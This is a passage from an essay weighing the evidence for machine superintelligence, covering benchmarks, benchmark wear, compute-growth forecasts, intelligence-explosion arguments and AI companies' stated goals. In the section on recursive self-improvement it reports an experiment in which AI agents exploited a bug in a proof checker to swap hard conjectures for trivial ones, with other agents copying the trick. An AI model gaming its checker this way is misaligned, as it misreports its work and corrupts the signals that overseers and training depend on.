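On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, an AI system was right 83% of the time. Generalist doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet were right 36% of the time, and those without these aids were right 22% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

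Microsoft had reported a similar gap in 2025, when an earlier version scored 85.5% and 21 doctors scored 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the doctors had no access to textbooks or colleagues, which they would have in practice. In the new study, reference materials raised the doctors' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind. The doctors still worked alone, however, and the news site TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard.

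MAI-DxO therefore outperformed generalists working alone at one part of medicine. Nobody has yet shown that it outperforms a hospital's specialists. The cases were also simulations, and they did not establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

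Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the result a step towards "medical superintelligence". A machine that excelled only at medicine would be more like AlphaGo than a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but the study contains some evidence of generality. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, and the best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did not build specifically for medicine. Unlike improvements to a Go program, which only help it play Go, an improvement in such a model can help with diagnosis and programming at the same time.

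### Programming, robots and whole jobs

Results are more modest when a machine has to satisfy a demanding client or control a body.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to software on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. This is a harder standard than whether the program runs, because a working change can still be unacceptable if it duplicates existing code or will be difficult to maintain. In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so we cannot tell from this score whether the model is better or worse than human programmers without their scores on the same tasks.

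In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance could easily move the score by ten points in either direction. The result is evidence of breadth, because the same model also writes software and answers scientific questions, but it does not show superhuman performance. A simulation also leaves out some real-world difficulties, such as worn joints and slippery floors.

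Other tests measure how much work an agent can finish without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and then has agents attempt them. An agent's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

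Many jobs require an agent to succeed more than half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a mistake that makes it fail the task in each hour's worth of work. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks would succeed at 90% of tasks that take about 73 minutes and 99% of tasks that take about seven minutes. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so a fair comparison between agents and people has to record people's failures as well as their times.

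The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole paid jobs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on only six projects (2.5%). AI has improved a great deal since then, so this result is a baseline for later models, not a measure of what they can do now. It also shows how far scores for complete jobs can lag behind scores for the separate skills they require. An animation with one missing scene fails, however good the other scenes are, as in the O-ring models of Gans and Goldfarb.

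### Two readings of uneven results

An AI can prove theorems that no mathematician had proved and still fail in about two in five attempts to control a simulated robot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this unevenness because they reject a single scale of intelligence, but it is also a measured result that needs explaining.

One explanation is that general superintelligence is an idealisation that real systems never match. On this view, machines will keep surpassing people at particular tasks but will always have some important weaknesses, because any way of building a machine suits some tasks better than others. The other explanation is that the weaknesses are temporary and developers are removing them one by one. For example, AI had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis as of August, and Alpöge released the proof 102 days after Anthropic reported the failure.

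A single set of scores can't show whether machines will eventually catch up with people on every task or whether some gaps are permanent. Suppose that people are now better than machines at 40 tasks on a list of 100. If developers close half of the remaining gaps each year, 20 will be left after one year. If ten of the gaps are permanent and developers close half of the others each year, 25 will be left. A few doubtful gradings could hide that difference. After four years, though, only two or three gaps would remain in the first case, and the machines would arguably be better than people at virtually everything. About twelve would remain in the second case, which is too many to support that claim.

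To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test people and machines repeatedly on the same fixed list of tasks, under the same conditions. The idealised reading would gain support if the number of gaps between people and machines levelled off while developers were still adding money and computing power, or if training a model to close one gap regularly opened another. The view that superintelligence can be built would gain support if the number kept falling and old gaps stayed closed when researchers wrote new questions.

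Whether a computer can grade the remaining tasks also matters. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones work. Nobody can check as quickly whether a building is pleasant to live in or a company's strategy is wise. If AI catches up with people only where a computer can grade the work, many important gaps may last. Rapid progress on FrontierCode, whose standard is based on what maintainers would accept, would be some evidence that AI isn't limited in this way.

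Researchers would also need to test one system on the whole list. The results above come from an internal OpenAI model, an internal version of Claude, a panel of agents for medicine, and GPT-6.2 Astra for the robot. Someone could connect these systems and call the combination a single machine, which Bostrom's definition might allow. But the combination would still have to recognise which part to use and handle problems that need several parts at once, and separate tests do not measure those abilities.

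### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing systems, loses value as developers use it. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the hidden tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs.

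Memorised answers raise a model's score, while faulty tests can lower it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of such problems without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30% of those in the benchmark. It passes the 30% from memory and 60% of the rest, for a score of 72%. If instead the tests for one problem in ten reject correct repairs, a perfect programmer who has never seen the answers might score only 90%. A model that remembers the original repairs can pass even those faulty tests, so any gain above 90% may come from memory rather than skill.

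Benchmarks also stop being informative when most models do well on them. On a benchmark of 500 problems, a model with a true success rate of 90% can score two or three points higher or lower by chance, which may be more than the difference between the leading models.

Worn-out benchmarks make it harder to choose between the two readings. Memorised answers can make a gap seem to close when it has not, and the gap seems to reopen when researchers switch to a harder test. A model that scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 after scoring far higher on an older benchmark has not become worse at programming. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret and writing new ones of the same difficulty, although it is hard to be sure the difficulty is the same.

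Open problems in mathematics have no known answers that could leak, but each can be used as a test only once. If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, the hypothesis would no longer be an open problem on which to test the next model.

### From tested tasks to every task

A test establishes much more when the system succeeds, because success shows that the task is feasible. Claude's failure in August showed that one model had not proved the Riemann hypothesis with the methods and time available. By November, it was wrong to treat that failure as a limit on AI.

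Even if every task has a machine that does it better than people, there may be no single machine that does all of them better. Similarly, every running distance has someone who can beat most other people at it, but the best sprinter does not win marathons. Machines may be different because they can be combined more easily than runners can, but this needs to be tested.

Tests could still provide strong evidence for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which allows a few exceptions. Suppose a machine beat the best human experts at all of 100 tasks drawn at random from a long list of things that matter to people. If there were more than about 3% of tasks on the list at which it couldn't beat them, the chance of such a result would be less than 5%. With 1,000 tasks, the 3% figure would fall to about 0.3%, and it would reach zero only if every task on the list were tested.

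The calculation depends on choosing the tasks at random, which developers seldom do. They choose tasks that are impressive to solve or easy to set and grade, such as proving theorems and repairing software. A machine could pass thousands of these tests and still be worse than people at much of what the tests leave out.

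## Trend forecasts and the argument from self-improvement

Forecasters of superintelligence start from existing systems and consider how they might improve. Some extend the growth of computing power, which is easier to measure than ability. Others argue that once AI can do AI research, progress will lead to faster progress. Both arguments concern machines that engineers would build, but some versions of the second also include an idealisation, growth that reaches infinity on a particular date.

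### The growth of effective compute

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends:

- **Hardware:** a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.
- **Investment:** spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year.
- **Algorithms:** better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 a year.

The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. On this estimate, it grows tenfold a year and ten-billion-fold in a decade. For each copy of an AI system that a company can run today, it could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

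The three trends are not equally likely to last. Hardware has improved at about this rate for six decades. Investment cannot keep growing so fast for another ten years. If companies now spend $300 billion a year, for example, and that spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy within seven years. The figure for algorithms is uncertain even for the recent past. One estimate puts it at 6 instead of 3, which would raise the ten-year total about a thousandfold.

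Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if investment stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a given job by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which cost millions of dollars, would cost a few dollars after ten years. The forecast depends only on existing abilities getting cheaper, so it could hold even if no model became more capable.

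Superintelligence requires new abilities, but the calculation doesn't include how much ability additional computing power produces. The figure for algorithms comes from measuring how little computing power engineers need to match a result that a model has already achieved, such as the score of a well-known image classifier from 2012. It doesn't measure what the best model would gain from more computing power. Ten years of the forecast growth would add ten points of ability if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds one point on some scale, but would multiply ability by ten billion if ability grows in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes, and anything in between, possible.

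Researchers have partly filled this gap with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of smaller models and used to predict how larger ones will do. The formulas have often been accurate, although some have failed. They predict scores on tests that researchers already have, and a model might need abilities that none of those tests measure.

### Four pathways to superintelligence

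Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from human-level AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time.

On the scaling pathway, developers keep adding computing power and data to larger models, or run millions of fast copies of an AGI. Developers may run short of high-quality text before the end of this decade, and they would need ever more money, energy and chips. Simulations and practice against other AI systems can supply new data, but models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output can get worse.

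Another pathway to superintelligence is a new method of building AI, which might be needed if today's models cannot be made to keep learning after training. Nobody can extrapolate the date of such a breakthrough. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures, though AI assistants could make researchers more productive.

A group of AGIs working together, as people do in companies, could also be superintelligent even if no single member is. Human groups gain a lot from specialisation, but today's groups of AI agents often gain mainly from working in parallel. It is therefore unclear how much a million copies of one model could add to each other's abilities.

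The remaining pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. AI can improve code and chip designs, produce training data for its successors, or divide up work more efficiently. The process needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and people cannot easily judge work that is beyond their own abilities. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Using the checker's verdicts to train the next model would have rewarded cheating.

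Governments or companies could deliberately slow progress on all four pathways, perhaps after a serious accident, though commercial and military competition would work against a slowdown. Genewein and colleagues pair each of their seven frictions with something that might overcome it, and leave open which will be stronger. This supports their conclusion that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", but doesn't show that it is likely.

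### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That is too strong, because each machine might improve on the last by less. If the gains were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, every machine would design a better successor, yet none would be more than 22% better than the original. With a constant gain of 10%, the machines would be a hundred times better after 49 generations.

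The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into three premises:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI that is cleverer than anyone.
3. Within further decades, there will be a superintelligence, as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will follow. Chalmers adds to each the condition that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate effort prevents it.

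Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how engineers build the AI. They can usually improve a program or a training method, but a more accurate emulation of an ordinary brain would still have ordinary intelligence. He expects emulated brains would at least help researchers find a method they could extend.

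Good's argument depends mainly on its third premise. That premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers accepts that the thesis might fail, as it does in the example of shrinking gains, and that the argument may work on one scale of intelligence but fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

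Chalmers offers a version of the self-improvement argument with two requirements. Machines must have an ability, such as programming, that helps them create more of the same ability, and that ability must be linked to others that people care about. This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, so it avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to treating intelligence as one quantity. But the link is essential, because machines could rapidly get better at programming without getting better at diplomacy.

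### Why everything depends on returns

A simple equation shows what the proportionality thesis adds. Let I be a machine's ability to improve AI, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate

dI/dt = Iᵖ

In the equation dI/dt = Iᵖ, I is the system's ability and the exponent p describes the returns to ability. Doubling I raises the rate of improvement by 41% if p is 0.5, doubles it if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2. If I starts at 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)², eᵗ and 1/(1 − t), respectively.

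| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no solution |

The machine improves itself in every column, but growth is quadratic in one, exponential in the next and explosive in the last. Showing that AI can contribute to AI research is therefore not enough to predict explosive growth.

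In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses a standard model of research to give the exponent p an economic interpretation. If I measures how efficiently AI researchers run on a fixed stock of computers, then p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by 62%. Growth then explodes if β is 0.5, which makes p 1.2, but not if β is 1, which makes p 0.7. Ord points out that this would be an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

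When p is 2, I becomes infinite at t = 1, which is impossible for a real machine. The equation assumes that improvement is continuous, whereas developers have to design, train and test each new system. In 1985 Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction AIXI uses, imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they take one year to achieve the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, however, the computers are 64 times as fast after four years and double every month from then on. This growth is extremely fast, but it is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite.

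Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of improvement the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Any minimum generation time, even one second, prevents this. The "singularity" is therefore an idealisation. By Norton's test, it is a poor one for drawing conclusions about the end point, because there is no infinitely capable machine for real machines to approach. It can still describe the acceleration beforehand, as it does for the first four years of the computer example.

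An infinity can also come from the choice of scale. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a chess program whose quality rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If we measure it by 1/(1 − quality), its score follows the last column of the table and becomes infinite when the program plays perfectly, although its quality still rises steadily. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which could become infinite if an agent stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it remained worse than people at others.

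Hutter also distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from one of speed. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no change and would be no cleverer. To an outside observer, they would seem to do nearly three years' work in a day. Someone worried about losing control of AI might not care about the difference, but speed alone would not help the inhabitants with a problem they could not solve in any amount of time.

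### Do the growth assumptions have support?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that there is no good reason to expect their intelligence to then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, growth meets physical limits, and ability rises more slowly than computing power.

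Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find includes drug research, where a billion dollars of spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more effort into them. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would have the same trouble, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

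Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to multiply. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, companies could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. The semiconductor figures support a stronger reply. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, the workforce would grow much faster than the effort required, and each doubling would take only about 57% as long as the one before. Progress could therefore accelerate even as research productivity falls. But this calculation assumes that chip-making needs only researchers, when it also needs factories, which take years to build.

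Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This rules out infinite speed, but Ord notes that a tenfold increase would still fit a decade of AI progress into each year, even without an intelligence explosion.

The argument about computing power is weaker. Thorstad cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains, for example in chess ratings. As Ord explains, these ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither ratings nor odds are the one correct scale. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to find measures of ability that grow exponentially, and METR has since supplied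 one, although it covers mostly software tasks.

Thorstad is more persuasive about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports it mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small gap in ability determined whether someone could design a computer. This is a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it shows little about returns after a hundred rounds of improvement.

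Nobody has yet shown that the returns to self-improvement would stay high long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. That objection concerns how fast and how far intelligence would grow. A superintelligence could still arrive without an explosion, much as chess programs overtook the best players after decades of fairly steady improvement.

### Can AI learn everything from inside a data centre?

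In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon do all AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce a machine that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

He argues that machines, like people, get good at what they practise. The internet contains vast amounts of computer code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Learning to negotiate from such material is like learning chess from commentaries without seeing any games. Better algorithms might extract a thousand times more from each example, but they would gain nothing where there are no examples.

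Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. An isolated AI could not check whether its simulated customers or voters behaved like real ones, so it might improve only its test scores. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as exactly how much customers will pay for a new product.

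The best reply is that a machine doesn't need to have practised every job if it can learn new ones quickly, as people do. Once such a machine was put to work outside the data centre, its copies could work in thousands of places and share what they learned. Reed answers that AI researchers could not develop a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because they could develop the method on some kinds of problem and test it on others, including unfamiliar games, scientific data and software. Success on those tests would be evidence of general learning, though it would not guarantee success at negotiation.

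AI companies aren't isolated either. More than a billion people use their products, and every conversation or completed task can supply problems and feedback. Recent results partly support each side. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work, as Reed's argument would predict. But general-purpose language models also improved Microsoft's diagnostic system, so some ability carries over.

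Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing better AI methods from putting them to use, and argue that use spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Electric power took decades to raise factory productivity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, even AGI might matter no more than the internet or smartphones, and societies would have time to adapt.

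The main reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the adapting itself. A capable AI could plan a factory's new layout and train the staff. AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for anyone else. But if Reed is right, that research would soon run short of problems from the outside world, and slow adoption would then delay new AI abilities as well as their effects.

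Slow adoption doesn't show that superintelligence can't be built. A machine could outperform every doctor on a test years before hospitals had the legal rules and equipment to rely on it. The view of AI as normal technology is most useful as a warning against predicting AI's social effects from its abilities alone.

### How much AI research AI does now

AI already takes part in its own development. By late 2026 it writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Ord's examples include running experiments to improve AI systems and finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which neural networks depend on. According to Genewein and colleagues, AlphaEvolve has found faster matrix multiplication and improvements to chip circuits. They also mention an AI-assisted translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in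 under two weeks.

These facts show that the feedback exists, but not how strong it is. Coding is only part of the work on a new model, so the other parts can limit progress however fast coding gets. Companies may also use AI to pursue many more ideas, but that would help only if they had enough computing power to test them.

The loops differ greatly in length. An AI can revise the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training the model takes months to test, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Improvements in the shortest loop probably run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Ord therefore suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A fall from six months to six weeks would be much better evidence of acceleration than the share of code that AI writes.

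### How far to trust the trends

The forecast that present abilities will become much cheaper does not depend on exact figures. Five more years of fourfold annual cost reductions would make them about a thousand times cheaper, and even halving costs each year would make them 32 times cheaper.

Forecasts of self-improvement are far more sensitive to measurement error. In the equation above, ability at t = 1 is 2.59 if p is 0.9 and 2.87 if p is 1.1, a difference of about 10% that imprecise tests could easily miss. At t = 10, ability is 1,024 if p is 0.9 and infinite if p is 1.1. The returns may also change over time, so even a perfect measurement of p today would not show whether an explosion will happen. Ord concludes that data from a limited period can neither establish nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

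Accelerating progress would not prove that a singularity had begun. Ord considers it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over research from people, continue at a faster but constant rate once it has done so, and finally level off. Data from the first period could look much like the start of a singularity.

Thorstad gives an example of a forecast that failed in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an equation to past estimates of the world's population, which had been growing faster and faster. The equation implied that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, when it was actually a little over eight billion. Growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast, mainly because people were having fewer children, which the equation did not include.

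## What developers and surveyed experts say

Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build a superintelligence, and thousands of researchers have estimated in surveys when machines will outperform people at everything. Developers have seen unreleased models, so their opinions may reflect information that outsiders lack, but they also profit when investors and governments believe them.

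### Stated goals and definitions

OpenAI's original goal was AGI. In 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and be as productive as one of today's largest corporations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* reports that by January 2025 Altman, the chief executive, was confident that the company knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that it was turning its attention to superintelligence.

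In April 2026 OpenAI proposed changes to taxes, working hours and much else to prepare for superintelligent AI. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces the proposals with the words "As we move toward superintelligence", so they are advice about an expected event, not about a thought experiment. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people. Smith's *OpenAI Publishes 'Intelligence Age' Policy Blueprint for Superintelligence Transition*, an AI-generated news article, quotes a stricter definition from the proposals, under which the AI must outperform the smartest people "even when they are assisted by AI".

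That condition makes the standard rise whenever people's AI tools improve. Genewein and colleagues avoided this by limiting their experts to the technology of 2010.

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In its announcement, the company says superintelligence "is within reach" and describes a safe one as its only goal and product, but doesn't specify how capable it would be. Mark Zuckerberg was similarly vague in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted everyone to have a personal one to help with their goals.

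In November 2025 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called for a narrower system, a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people, works within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that narrow would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay says it could not do everything at once because experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, and people and laws can stand in the way. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected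 powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That period has now begun. Claude's recent proofs fit the description in mathematics, but the description also covers many other fields.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the most demanding standard for superintelligence. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Their research paper does not commit the company to building one.

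None of these organisations describes a maximally capable AI. Altman came closest in January 2025, when he said "With superintelligence, we can do anything else" (quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI’s ambitious leap toward superintelligence*). But he went on to describe tools that speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people could do alone, which is a large but finite improvement. The proofs that nobody can run AIXI or solve the halting problem therefore don't show that any of these companies is attempting the impossible.

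OpenAI's latest position also requires a finite machine. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman write that the company should keep building smarter AI but that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This position treats superintelligence as a range of abilities within which developers could choose to stop. Setting the limits also requires a way to measure how far a machine is ahead of people, which is difficult if, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, intelligence has no single scale.

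### Opponents who think it can be built

Some of the people who take superintelligence most seriously want its development prohibited for now. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute published that month's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

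The campaign uses two definitions of superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, reproduced in the forum post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A machine that beat everyone at 60 tasks out of 100 and lost at the other 40 would meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. Anyone drafting a law would have to choose between the definitions, although people can sign a petition without doing so.

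Signing doesn't require believing that superintelligence is coming soon, either. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed, and he has estimated that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. A person can consistently expect little from today's AI and want a ban on something much more capable. The 65,000 signatures are therefore evidence that many people consider superintelligence possible enough to be worth prohibiting, but they can't be counted as forecasts.

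The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Neither of the campaign's definitions mentions control. MIRI and the developers disagree about whether people could control a machine that outperforms them, and a definition cannot settle that. The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is evidence about what the public wants, not about whether control is possible.

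### Does the forecast serve the forecasters?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, thinks most discussion of superintelligence is really about power. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that companies benefit from predicting a machine that could save or destroy humanity. The prediction, he says, justifies enormous investment in firms that have not shown they can make a steady profit, and makes their leaders seem like indispensable guardians. It also draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers and the trauma of people who view violent material to train filters.

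Since the middle of the twentieth century, people have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. O'Sullivan considers this timescale convenient for them because it is close enough to justify demanding money now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable soon. The money also draws researchers away from other kinds of AI, which helps the prediction succeed.

However, a motive for predicting superintelligence does not show whether it can be built. O'Sullivan accepts this, writing that the argument does not concern whether AGI or superintelligence "does or does not arrive". The claim that the prophecy fulfils itself can be true only if the machine can be built, because money and talent cannot speed up the development of something impossible.

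A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it whether or not it is true. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is within reach if that is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that only to about 53% after the announcement. If the company had only a 10% chance of making the announcement when it was false, the probability should rise to 90%. The more a company would gain from a false announcement, the closer it is likely to be to the first case.

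OpenAI's forecasts have not all been exaggerated. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, its agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecast was so modest that it was probably not meant only to impress investors.

Altman's predictions have a mixed record. The Washington Times (2025) reported three that he made in June 2025: agents that do "real cognitive work" in 2025, systems that find novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do physical tasks in 2027. The newspaper added that he had a large financial incentive. The 2026 prediction came true. The 2025 prediction is harder to judge, because agents could already write useful software that year but failed at almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.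 Altman also wrote that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people relied on it. That is a claim about influence, and the electricity grid is also more powerful than any human in that sense without being a superintelligence.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that in October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. These private remarks suggest that talk of superintelligence is not merely advertising, although a chief executive also has reasons to impress the staff.

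Profit cannot explain the views of everyone who expects such machines. Hinton left Google in 2023 over fears about AI's future, and gained nothing from its share price by warning of extinction. O'Sullivan attributes the views of people outside the companies to philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, who paid for research and advice about extreme risks. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused executives who warn of danger of wanting regulation that would protect them from new competitors, but his own investments would benefit from lighter regulation. Financial interests are common on every side, so dismissing views because of them would rule out nearly every view about AI.

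*Noema*, the magazine that published O'Sullivan's essay, took a more moderate line on OpenAI's policy proposals. Its article *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* warns that proposals from large technology companies will probably serve the companies' own interests, but still considers OpenAI's worth serious attention. Readers can treat forecasts the same way, expecting bias but still checking the reasons behind them.

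### What spending shows

Spending is more convincing than words, because investors lose money if they are wrong. In February 2025, Safe Superintelligence was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*). The company planned no product other than superintelligence, so the valuation seems to be a fairly direct bet on it.

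But an investor can make that bet while expecting to lose it. If a successful company would be worth $3 trillion, a valuation of $30 billion makes sense at a 1% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting. If it would be worth $300 billion, the chance would have to be 10%. Investors might also hope to sell their shares at a higher price before anyone knows whether the machine works, or expect a larger company to buy the firm for its researchers. The valuation shows that some wealthy people think the project has at least some chance of success.

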